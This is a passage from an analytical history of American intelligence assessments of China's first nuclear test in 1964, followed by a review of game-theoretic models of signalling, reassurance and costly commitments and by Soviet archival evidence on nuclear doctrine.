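The intelligence agencies had reached a similar view in July. In the Special National Intelligence Estimate *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), they found it hard to conceive of a situation in which China would be likely to use nuclear weapons first in the next decade or so. They wrote that China would not take significantly greater military risks, but in the next paragraph they wrote that it would feel much stronger and probably become more assertive in conflicts on its borders. The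 acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau objected in a footnote that these statements were inconsistent, and that there was too little evidence about how China judged American intentions to support the second.

### What the Chinese army told its officers

In 1963 analysts got better evidence of what Chinese leaders believed, when the American government released 29 issues of a secret bulletin. The Chinese army's political department had produced them between January and August 1961, only for party members commanding at regimental level or above. Alice Langley Hsieh, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, used the bulletins in *Communist China's Military Doctrine and Strategy* (1963) to test the public image of a reckless China. She had already published a book arguing that Chinese leaders understood nuclear weapons well.

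The bulletins suggest that the Chinese army did not consider the bomb a paper tiger. Marshal Ye Jianying, one of its leading strategists, told a training conference that if war came within three to five years, his forces would have to rely on hand weapons. Because the enemy was stronger at a distance, he said, Chinese soldiers should fight at night and at less than two hundred metres. Hsieh observed that at this range the enemy would also find it hard to use nuclear weapons against them without killing its own men. An instruction of June 1961 called for new barracks and factories to be camouflaged and built far from cities, in or near hills. Another report put weapons and munitions output in the first half of the year at only 15.9 per cent of the plan.

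Ye repeated the official line that men decide wars, but he also said that atomic bombs could "only" destroy a country's centres and economic reserves, which Hsieh called a very big "only". The Chinese party publicly mocked the idea that a small war might set off a nuclear one, but Hsieh found signs in the bulletins that its commanders worried about local conflicts escalating if the United States stepped in. Their ideas about nuclear war with the United States were entirely defensive.

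Hsieh inferred that China's habit of calculating risks would outlast its shortage of weapons, though with a bomb it might find more openings for small gains along its borders. The army had expressed this caution when it was short of fuel, steel and aircraft in the middle of an economic disaster, so weakness might have explained it. Hsieh's inference rests partly on a speech that Ye gave in April 1961, urging the army to pay attention to its own survival and to protect itself from disaster even "when we ourselves employ" weapons of mass destruction. Ye was already thinking of a time when China would have such weapons, and he still expected it to be vulnerable.

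Hsieh's inference went further than the documents could prove. They covered only eight months, and the department that issued them meant to expose the army's faults, so they probably made it look weaker than it was. They also came from soldiers, while the decision to use a nuclear weapon would have been Mao's. Hsieh wrote that a careful reader of published Chinese military writing would have found little in them startling. But the documents were not meant for foreign readers, and they support the weakest step in Johnson's argument, the claim that the Chinese saw the imbalance much as he did.

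Later evidence gives less support to Hsieh's suggestion that China might equip its ground forces with tactical nuclear weapons to keep the United States out of local wars. The bulletins mentioned training senior units to use such weapons, but there is little sign that China ever built its forces around them.

### The argument over a preventive attack

Robert Johnson next considered whether the United States should attack the plants anyway. In April 1964, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (Johnson, 1964) compared an open attack in response to Chinese aggression, an open attack justified by arms control agreements, and covert action by the United States or Taiwan. From the start, Johnson ruled out an attack with no political justification because it would do too much political damage.

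Johnson estimated that even a successful attack would put the plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, and China would have learned from the first attack. Stopping the programme for good would require destroying the research laboratories and probably killing the scientists, but nobody could identify a laboratory from the air. The United States also couldn't be sure it had found all the factories. Johnson knew of two, a supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium plant at Lanzhou, and suspected that there might be others. If the bombers missed one and China went on to test a weapon, the United States would have suffered the political damage of an attack for little gain.

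He also saw that the military and political timing conflicted. Striking early was better militarily, but an attack would be easiest to justify as a response to a major Chinese invasion, which was among the least likely things for China to do. Without an invasion, Washington would have to explain why it was bombing a capability it had been telling Asian governments not to worry about. A public threat to bomb the plants would only lead China to put air defences around them. Covert action looked the most feasible politically, especially in response to Chinese aggression, but he doubted it would work, and China might retaliate against Taiwan.

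Johnson concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability was not significant enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. That conclusion depended on his earlier judgement that China would be cautious. His doubts about the targets and the length of the delay would have troubled even someone who thought China was dangerous, because they did not depend on that earlier judgement.

Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much" and underrated the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. That December, after the test, George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, criticised the April paper. He argued that comparing the total damage each side could do was misleading, because the United States would suffer far more from losing two or three of its largest cities than China would from losing its own. He also thought Johnson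 had given too little weight to how an attack would affect other countries tempted to build a bomb. His first point was a fair one about deterrence, but it only explains why a few Chinese missiles might eventually restrain the United States, not why China would fire them first.

When the president and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, they left open the possibility of acting together with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and showed no interest. The president had reasons for holding back besides Robert Johnson's analysis, a summary of which had reached him in May. He was weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. He might well have decided the same way even if he had thought China reckless.

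### How the forecasts turned out

Johnson's study of October 1963 contains several forecasts that are specific enough to check.

| Subject | Johnson's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Exceedingly unlikely unless the mainland was under serious attack | None |
| Nuclear blackmail | Implicit threats more likely than open ones, except perhaps in a crisis | Open threats rare |
| Probing under a nuclear umbrella | Likely | Several limited conflicts, with little sign that China relied on the bomb |
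| Demonstration explosions in a crisis | Possible | None known |
| Size of the force | Most likely a slow move towards a major arsenal and intercontinental missiles | First intercontinental missiles in 1981, but a small arsenal until the 2020s |
| Bombs in India, Japan or Australia | A significant possibility only in India | India tested a device in 1974 |

The most important forecast, that China would not use nuclear weapons first, was right. Burr and Richelson judge that the officials who expected a nuclear China to avoid aggression proved far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy were in their worst fears. This seems correct, though Johnson's forecast was about a China that faced overwhelming American power, as it did. The outcome cannot show what China would have done without that constraint. No one mounted the kind of attack on the mainland that Johnson thought might lead China to use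 the bomb, so that possibility was not tested either.

He hedged his prediction about blackmail so much that it would have been hard to prove wrong. He thought China's weakness would discourage it from making explicit threats, but that it might still try them where they promised a political gain. In the best-known later example, a Chinese general reportedly told Chas Freeman, a former American official, in 1995 that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Freeman understood this as a warning that the United States could no longer threaten China with nuclear weapons as it had in the 1950s. Such a warning is closer to deterrence than to blackmail, though people in Taipei could reasonably have taken the remark as blackmail.

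Johnson's least successful prediction was that China would probe, taking limited action against places where the American commitment was doubtful to find out whether its small nuclear force would protect it. China did use force again, against South Vietnam in the Paracel Islands in 1974 and against Vietnam in 1979, but it is hard to find a case where it was testing whether its nuclear weapons would protect it from the United States. The State Department's intelligence bureau denied in its footnote that China would take significantly greater risks, and that forecast fits China's relations with the United States better.

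The border fighting of 1969 doesn't fit either view well. Most historians think Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol that March, when China had at most a few dozen nuclear weapons and no secure way to protect them. Johnson's argument about vulnerable weapons implies that China should have been especially careful with a nuclear superpower next door. Moscow did threaten to attack the Chinese nuclear programme in August, which was the danger Johnson had described, but the threat came from a different country and after China had already taken the risk.

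His forecast of a major arsenal was wrong for about half a century if it refers to the number of warheads. Chinese leaders stopped at a level he had mentioned only as a less likely alternative. He reasoned that China might decide the gains from catching up with the superpowers were too small to justify the enormous cost, and settle for a limited regional force. It might then advertise its restraint and campaign for disarmament. He called this speculative but plausible enough to plan for. China's statement of 16 October 1964, with its pledge and its proposal for a world summit, closely resembled the campaign he had imagined, although China issued it on the day of its first test and kept developing long-range missiles.

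The alarmed officials were partly right, since India did build a bomb and China's was one of its reasons. But bombing China in 1964 might not have prevented this. Johnson agreed that an attack would remove India's immediate incentive, but he estimated that it would return within about five years.

### A different bomb from a different plant

American analysts judged China's intentions rather more accurately than its industrial capabilities, although analysts usually find capabilities easier to judge.

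The explosive material for an atomic bomb is usually either plutonium, which is produced in a reactor, or uranium that a large plant has enriched until nearly all of it is the isotope uranium-235. American analysts expected China to use plutonium, partly because a simple bomb needs less plutonium than uranium and enrichment is laborious. In 1963 a spy plane photographed a heavily guarded site at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium plant, and the analysts took it for a reactor. It was actually making reactor fuel components and a uranium compound needed for enrichment.

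The July 1963 Special National Intelligence Estimate described the enrichment plant at Lanzhou as far from finished. Its main building seemed to have half the floor space it needed or less, and the latest photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. The estimate predicted no weapons-grade uranium before 1966, and probably none until 1968 or 1969. But Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory batch in January 1964, six months after the estimate.

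The analysts' errors happened to cancel out for a while. They calculated that China would test a plutonium device in late 1964 or 1965 if the supposed reactor ran into normal difficulties. The date was a good estimate, although the device used uranium-235 from a different plant. More information then made the forecast worse. By August 1964 analysts thought the reactor had started late, and they pushed the expected test back into 1965 despite the tower at the test site. On 15 October the CIA's head of scientific intelligence abandoned the plutonium argument and predicted a test within six to eight months. China exploded its device the next day. American aircraft collected dust from the cloud, and by 20 October chemists had found uranium-235 in it.

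Some people had been closer to the truth. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that Lanzhou was already running in 1963, but apparently nobody in Washington took the report seriously. The brothers Albert and Richard Latter, both American nuclear advisers, warned the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. Burr reports in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that early in 1964 Premier Zhou Enlai told the president of Mali that China would test in October, and asked for his political support. Zhou's statement was a better guide than the photographs. He was speaking privately to a friendly government whose help he wanted, and he had no obvious reason to name a false month.

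Analysts also misjudged the pace of China's weapons development in both directions. They expected China to need three or four years after its first test to build a warhead small enough for a missile, but it took two. In 1965, American naval intelligence thought China was only a few years from having a submarine that could fire ballistic missiles at Hawaii or California, but China did not test-launch a ballistic missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

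These mistakes did little damage to Johnson's forecast of Chinese behaviour. He had accepted the late date for Lanzhou and assumed that China could make only one or two weapons a year, but he had also considered what would happen if it had a hundred and reached the same conclusion. The mistakes would have mattered much more if the United States had attacked. In 1964 Johnson still described Lanzhou as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, when it was already producing material for the bomb. A commando raid on Baotou alone, the target Kennedy had asked about, would have left Lanzhou untouched.

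### Lin Biao's essay

The argument about Chinese rhetoric continued after the test. In September 1965 Lin Biao, China's defence minister, published *Long Live the Victory of People's War!*, a long essay on the lessons of the war against Japan. He compared North America and Western Europe to the cities of the world, and Asia, Africa and Latin America to its countryside. Mao's armies had won power in China by taking the countryside and surrounding the cities, and Lin suggested that world revolution would follow a similar course.

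Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and other senior officials read this as a plan for aggression, and some compared it to Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. They had some grounds for concern, because the author commanded China's armed forces and China was supplying the communist guerrillas the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Johnson too had expected China to make covert support for insurgents a main instrument of its policy in Asia.

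RAND analysts David Mozingo and Thomas Robinson took a different view that November in *Lin Piao on "People's War"* (1965). They pointed to passages in which Lin insists that revolutionaries must make their own revolution, and that a movement relying on foreign aid, even from socialist countries, cannot win or keep its victory. They thought Lin was mainly addressing the Vietnamese communists. American troops had arrived in force that year, and in their reading he was advising Hanoi to prepare for a longer, more defensive guerrilla war and not to expect Chinese soldiers to win it.

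The secret bulletins also record Marshal Ye telling colleagues in 1961 that the army was compiling its combat manuals partly for other nations still fighting for their liberation. Hsieh concluded that the Chinese saw their own methods of war as a model for such movements. An army that writes manuals for foreign revolutionaries is trying to spread revolution, as McNamara feared, but it may be doing so because it does not intend to send its own troops. Ye had credited Lin with the tactics of close fighting, which were those of a force that expected to be outgunned.

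China's conduct in Vietnam largely supports Mozingo and Robinson on the main point. China sent no infantry to fight in the South, and it avoided a wider war with the United States. But from 1965 it sent large numbers of engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam, so Hanoi did not have to rely only on itself. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara wrote that he and his colleagues had been blinded by their assumptions about China and had missed how badly its foreign policy was going in the autumn of 1965.

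## What formal models say about words, actions and constraints

McNamara and the RAND analysts disagreed about what Lin Biao meant in his essay. Game theorists first ask whether a foreign reader could learn anything from such a statement. In their models, a sender has a hidden characteristic, called its type, such as being cautious or reckless. A receiver sees what the sender says and does and revises its estimate of the type. A statement or action is evidence only if one type would be more likely than the other to produce it. Theorists call it pooling when both types behave alike, so that the receiver learns nothing, and separation when they behave differently enough for the receiver to tell them apart.

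### When free words carry information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender with private information sends a message that has no direct effect on either side's payoff, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender may want a different action from the one the receiver would choose if it knew the truth.

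Suppose a small ally knows how dangerous a new nuclear power is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its protector thinks every value equally likely. The protector wants to send a force that matches the danger. The ally always wants a force 10 points larger and no more, because foreign troops are unpopular at home. The protector can't believe exact figures, because if it did, the ally would add 10 to the truth every time. The ally can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The protector would answer the lower claim with a force of 15 and the higher claim with 65, the middle of each range. When the true danger is 20, the ally would like a force of 30, which is much closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

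If the ally wants 5 points too much, its statements can divide the scale into three ranges, and if it wants 1 point too much, they can divide it into seven. Once it wants 25 points too much, nothing it says about the danger can be informative. In Sobel and Crawford's general result, too, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in, and talk tends to be more informative when the two sides want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) found some incorrect statements in the proof of one of the theorems but confirmed the theorem itself.

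Taiwan was in roughly the ally's position in 1963. Its intelligence service believed the Lanzhou plant was already running, but its leaders were also asking for American help with raids on the Chinese plants, so officials in Washington had a reason to discount the report.

It is harder for a new nuclear power to convince its adversaries than it is for an ally to convince them. Whatever it plans to do, it would like its adversaries to relax or to fear it, so a cautious government and a reckless one have reason to say the same thing. This made China's 1964 no-first-use pledge hard to assess. But even adversaries share some interests. Neither China nor the United States wanted the other to mistake a missile test for an attack, so each would have had some reason to believe the other's advance notice of a test.

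Talk about several issues can also be informative even when talk about any one of them would not be, according to a 2007 model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Trager (2024) cites in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*. The intuition is that a government can easily exaggerate how much it cares about one dispute, but when it ranks two disputes, it has to play one down to play the other up. When Mao claimed to be unafraid of nuclear war, he did not have to play down another issue.

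Economists use a different model for facts that the receiver can check. In that model, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The receiver therefore has reason to be suspicious of silence, because a sender with good news would show it. A government could let inspectors count its missiles, and its neighbours might infer something from a refusal. It can't open its plans to checking in this way, because there is nothing to inspect.

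### Tying hands and sinking costs

A statement can become informative if making it falsely would hurt the speaker. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling considered how the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it would fight a nuclear war for an ally, when doing so might be suicidal. His answer, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, was that a government could make it impossible, or extremely damaging to itself, to go back on its word. The small American garrison in West Berlin couldn't have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

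*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by making a threat that would be damaging to abandon, for instance because voters would punish a retreat. They incur these "audience costs" only if the opponent challenges the threat and they back down. Leaders sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever happens next.

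Sinking costs works because determined and half-hearted states value the prize differently. If a province is worth 10 to a determined state and 3 to a half-hearted one, and mobilising costs 5, only the determined state gains by mobilising to keep it. The opponent can therefore infer from the mobilisation that the state is determined. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, because a threat that succeeds costs them nothing, but they run a greater risk of war, because they can no longer back down without a substantial penalty if the opponent defies the threat.

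Fearon left open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to hold in every real crisis. One reason may be that real signals combine the two methods. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money and also makes a state readier to fight by improving its chances of victory. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again.

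Reiter's more basic objection is that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They prefer commitments that leave them a way out. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes that the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. If Reiter and Trachtenberg are right, Fearon's logic may be sound, but an observer will rarely see a government that has truly bound itself.

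China would face a small penalty of this kind for breaking its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because each time Chinese leaders repeated the pledge, they gave foreign governments more reason to condemn China for breaking it. However, a government desperate enough to fire a nuclear weapon first would probably care little about condemnation, so the penalty does little to separate a sincere pledge from an insincere one.

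### Quek's four mechanisms

Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The sender incurs a sunk cost at once, whatever it does later, but incurs a tied-hands cost only if it later backs down. Fearon hadn't considered the other two combinations. An instalment cost, in Quek's terms, is one that the sender will incur later in any case. A reducible cost is one that it incurs at once but can offset by carrying out the threat.

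An American nuclear base abroad involves both a sunk cost, to build it, and an instalment cost, to guard and maintain it for years afterwards. Quek estimates the instalment cost at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. An observer should discount instalments somewhat, because the sender might stop paying them.

Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. They are expensive and do little to win a war, but they make war less terrible for the side that has them, so a government that has built them is more willing to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Four days later, just before he wrote a letter proposing a settlement, Khrushchev learned that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek treats the evacuation and the hospital preparations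 as reducible costs. But Khrushchev also learned that day that American forces were on very high alert and might be about to invade Cuba, so it is impossible to say how much the hospital report contributed to his proposal.

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about only one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

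| Mechanism | When X bears the cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if X does not carry out its threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but X recovers it by carrying out its threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high-cost threat was clearly more believable than a free one when the cost was sunk or reducible, and somewhat more believable when it tied X's hands. When the cost came in instalments, the difference could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other three mechanisms, the low-cost threat was rated slightly less credible than the free one, though these differences could also be due to chance. Quek suggests that a low-cost signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to bear the cost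 of a stronger one. Even with a sunk cost of zero, 54 per cent of participants found the threat credible.

Readers should be cautious about comparing the mechanisms, because the average ratings in the first column run from 3.11 to 4.45 even though all four are for essentially the same thing, a threat that costs nothing. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost under any mechanism except reducible costs. The wording of the scenarios evidently mattered a good deal, perhaps because the people who read about tied hands had to think about X breaking its word. Comparisons within a row are safer because only the number changes.

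The experiment measured what ordinary people believed about imaginary countries. Quek cites a study in which an elite group responded to costly signals much as the general public did, so the choice of participants may not be a serious problem. A more important limitation here is that every scenario was a threat. Observers of a new nuclear power also want to know whether it will hold back, and proving restraint takes a different kind of costly signal, such as giving up something that only a reckless actor would badly want.

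### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's belief. Let *p* be the probability, before the evidence, that an actor is reckless, *r* the chance that a reckless actor would produce the evidence, and *c* the chance that a cautious one would. After seeing the evidence, the observer should put the probability that the actor is reckless at *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*c*). The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any estimate of China. In every row, *p* is 20 per cent.

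| Evidence | Chance if reckless | Chance if cautious | New probability of reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellicose talk | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Cautious conduct while weak | 70% | 95% | 16% |
| Forgoing a build-up it could afford | 20% | 80% | 6% |

Bellicose talk barely changes the estimated probability that an actor is reckless, because a weak but cautious state also has good reason to sound unafraid. Cautious conduct changes it a little more. Forgoing a build-up changes it the most, because a reckless actor with the money would probably have built the weapons. But if the actor is too poor for a large arsenal, a reckless government might forgo a build-up 95 per cent of the time and a cautious one 98 per cent, which would lower the estimate only from 20 per cent to 19.5. It therefore matters a great deal whether China's arsenal was small before 1980 from choice or from poverty, and its small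 arsenal in the richer decades afterwards is better evidence of caution.

Weakness similarly pushes reckless and cautious actors towards the same behaviour, so an observer can easily predict what a weak actor will do but struggles to tell which type it is. Suppose the observer in the second row has seen one cautious episode and expects the actor to be just as weak in the next. The chance that the actor will behave cautiously again is about 91 per cent. If the actor instead grows strong, and a strong reckless actor would be cautious only 20 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 83 per cent. The risk of rash behaviour nearly doubles, from 9 to 17 per cent, although the observer's opinion of the actor has not changed.

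Robert Johnson's 1963 forecast rested largely on China's weakness. That was good enough for the next decade, because he could be fairly sure that the American advantage would last.

Observers can easily give quiet years too much weight. If an analyst treated ten cautious episodes as independent evidence, the estimate would fall from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the same constraint, fear of American retaliation, restrained the actor each time, the later episodes add little evidence to the first, and the right figure is much closer to 16 per cent.

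### Reassurance and shifts of power

The probabilities in the table do not account for strategy. An actor that knows it is being judged may behave well to influence the judgement, and the more weight observers give to good behaviour, the more a hostile actor gains by imitating it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, states that want only to be safe end up in conflict because they mistrust one another.

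In the model, two states each choose whether to cooperate. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. In a single round, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to be benign. Below that level, two benign states would compete even though both would do better by cooperating.

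Kydd adds an earlier round with different stakes. If those stakes are very low, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust, then cheat in the second round. If they are very high, a benign state will be too frightened to cooperate. At intermediate stakes, the benign state takes the risk while the hostile state would rather cheat at once, so cooperation in the first round identifies a benign state. With the payoffs above, and a probability *t* below one half that the other side is benign, this requires first-round stakes between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times those of the second round. When *t* is 20 per cent, the range is 40 to 67 per cent of the second-round stakes.

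A suitable level of stakes exists however low the initial trust is, because both types lose equally from being cheated but only the hostile type gains by cheating. Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range of suitable stakes narrows quickly as trust falls. When *t* is 10 per cent, the stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent of the later stakes, and a real government could hardly judge a treaty's importance that precisely.

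Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model implies, and low initial trust reduced cooperation much more than it should have. Even the best signals left players with considerable doubt. The narrow range may partly explain this, but people also seem to have been slow to trust evidence that should have persuaded them.

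Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that an uncertain state may do better to risk cooperation than to compete, since competition can turn a benign rival into an enemy. He and Kydd, among others, think a state can show good intentions by cutting its forces, buying mainly defensive weapons, or passing up easy chances to expand. An expansionist gives up more by taking these steps than a state that never meant to attack. Critics answer that arms cuts also leave a peaceful state vulnerable, so it may not dare to make them.

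Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state with hostile goals often cooperates because others can still punish it, so its cooperation may be weak evidence of what it will do when they no longer can. However, a rising state's threats, such as a threat to fight over an island, become more believable as it grows stronger. A new nuclear power may thus find it easier to convince others that it is dangerous than that it is safe.

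Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. In many models the greediest states show their aims immediately because they don't want to wait, so even a few quiet years help to rule out the most impatient kind of aggressor. A further difficulty, he argues, is that observers often can't tell which issue motivates an action. A state that uses force over one island may care only about that island, or it may want to dominate the region, and a state that wants to dominate the region will claim to care only about the island.

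An observer can partly overcome this through its own policy. In Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), a declining state applies limited containment to a rising one without going to war. A hostile rising state then has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so a rising state's cooperation is better evidence of its intentions. In the model, this evidence is good enough to avert a preventive war even when power is shifting a great deal. Constraints usually hide an actor's type, but this seems to depend on whether good behaviour removes the constraint. If others will attack a state only if it misbehaves, every type has reason to behave. If they will contain it to some extent however it behaves, a hostile state can't escape containment by pretending, so it has less reason to pretend.

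Haynes finds in *A Question of Costliness* that, under some conditions, shorter time horizons encourage hedging and make it harder for a benign state to show that it is benign. This would be a particular problem for leaders who feared an attack soon, as Chinese leaders had reason to in 1964.

### Rosato and his critics

Sebastian Rosato thinks most of this optimism is misplaced. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force against its main rivals, and that they have every reason to keep those plans secret, even in a democracy. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and he rejects each kind.

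Some scholars infer intentions from what a state is like at home. Rosato replies that historians with full access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. He adds that even a state known to want only security might plan to get it by destroying its rivals. He doesn't think a shared ideology helps either, and says that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. That example is weak, because many historians would not call Imperial Germany liberal. His argument that a state's goals don't reveal how it will pursue them is better, and China's wish not to be bullied is a good example.

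He is equally doubtful that behaviour reveals intentions. Great powers seldom disarm much, because disarming would leave them vulnerable and they need weapons for many purposes. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive. International institutions have rarely been able to punish a powerful member that broke the rules. A state's past use of force is a guide only if its leaders, goals and circumstances stay the same. Aggressive states have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful states may want to look fierce to deter attack. Observers faced both problems in October 1964, when Chinese leaders promised restraint and encouraged revolution in the same statement.

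Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato's original article in the winter of 2015–16. They argued that a state needs only enough confidence to justify cooperating, not near certainty. This fits the model above, in which a benign state should cooperate at 50 per cent confidence. Rosato may well be right that great powers can rarely be sure of each other and still be wrong that they must therefore compete. Kydd's model also bears on Rosato's claim that incentives to deceive make good behaviour worthless as evidence, because at intermediate stakes a hostile state loses more than it gains by imitating a benign one.

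Haas and Owen have both written books arguing that ideology strongly affects which states leaders see as threats. This is mainly a claim about what leaders believe, and leaders can be wrong to trust a government that resembles their own. So it is a stronger objection to Rosato's prediction that great powers will always compete than to his claim that they can't know each other's plans.

Rosato developed his answer in a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), which argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that others mean well. He says this holds even in cases that supposedly involved mutual trust, such as Germany and Russia under Bismarck, or Britain and the United States around 1900. In the chapter *Against Optimism*, he also disputes the argument that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one.

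How much several weak clues reveal together depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that a reckless actor is half as likely as a cautious one to produce each of three clues, and that an observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the actor is reckless. If the clues are independent, they lower that estimate to 3 per cent. But if the actor is trying to deceive foreigners, one decision to appear peaceful could produce a moderate speech, a friendly treaty and a troop withdrawal. The observer would then have little more than one clue, and the estimate should fall only to about 11 per cent. The possibility of deception, which Rosato emphasises, is therefore a good reason to look for clues with different causes, such as secret instructions to officers and budget decisions, but combining clues can still be useful.

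His best argument is that a state's intentions may change. Leaders die, governments fall, and the same people change their minds when they become stronger. Suppose an observer knew for certain that a state was cautious, but each year brought a 2 per cent chance that a reckless leadership would take over for good. After ten years, the observer should be only 82 per cent sure that the state was still cautious. Today's leaders can't send a signal that removes this doubt unless it binds their successors. The argument supports keeping up some defences and revising the estimate regularly, but it gives much less support to treating a state as an enemy today.

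### What the models assume

In most of these models an actor keeps the same type throughout, and the receiver knows what each type wants but not which one it faces. The second assumption is as doubtful as the first. American officials in 1964 didn't agree on what a reckless China would be like. Kennedy's advisers worried about a government that might not mind losing half its people, whereas Johnson thought the realistic danger was a government that would probe along its borders. A quiet year would be strong evidence against the first kind of government but hardly any against the second.

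The models also can't supply the probabilities. The drop to 6 per cent in the table depends on the guess that a reckless actor would forgo an affordable build-up only 20 per cent of the time. An analyst who thought such an actor would hold back 60 per cent of the time, to avoid alarming its neighbours, would arrive at 16 per cent. Two analysts can use Bayes' rule to find exactly where they disagree, but they need knowledge of the country to settle the disagreement.

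Formal models also simplify by treating a state as one actor with one plan. Lin Biao, the generals who wrote the secret bulletins and Mao himself may have wanted different things, so a signal from one of them did not necessarily reveal what the others intended.

The same model can also have several outcomes. In Kydd's game, one possible outcome is always that both sides refuse to cooperate, whatever their types, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this outcome aside because he thinks it unrealistic for states that trust each other to choose it. It seems less far-fetched for states with a long history of hostility.

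A signal can be good evidence and still fail to convince its receiver. Kydd's result describes what a rational receiver should believe, but players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment often kept doubting partners who had given them good reason for trust. In an earlier experiment by Quek, determined players were more likely to send a costly signal, but their opponents were no more likely to back down after receiving one.

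## Declared doctrines and threats checked against later archives

Unlike an experimenter running a laboratory game, governments seldom learn for certain which of the other players are hostile. China's nuclear archives remain mostly closed, but West Germany acquired the papers of its old enemy, the East German army, when East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, and Soviet generals began talking to American researchers as the Soviet Union fell apart. Historians can use this evidence to check whether China's combination of bold talk and cautious nuclear practice in 1964 was typical.

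### Soviet writing on winning a nuclear war

Soviet military textbooks of the 1960s taught officers that a nuclear war would be terrible and that socialism would win it. Mao had made a similar claim in Moscow in 1957. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, examine its secret intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces and write an assessment to compete with the official one. The group's chairman, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, took the Soviet texts more or less literally. According to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed "nuclear war could be fought and won". Most American specialists thought the Soviet Union did not want such a war but would try to win one if it came. Several members of Team B later joined the Reagan administration.

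In the early 1990s John Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst, asked Soviet marshals, missile designers and party officials what they had really thought. He used the interviews in a Pentagon study and his doctoral thesis. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) publishes and summarises the Pentagon study. The officials told Hines that a 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, officers briefed the leadership on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. When they asked the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"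 By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

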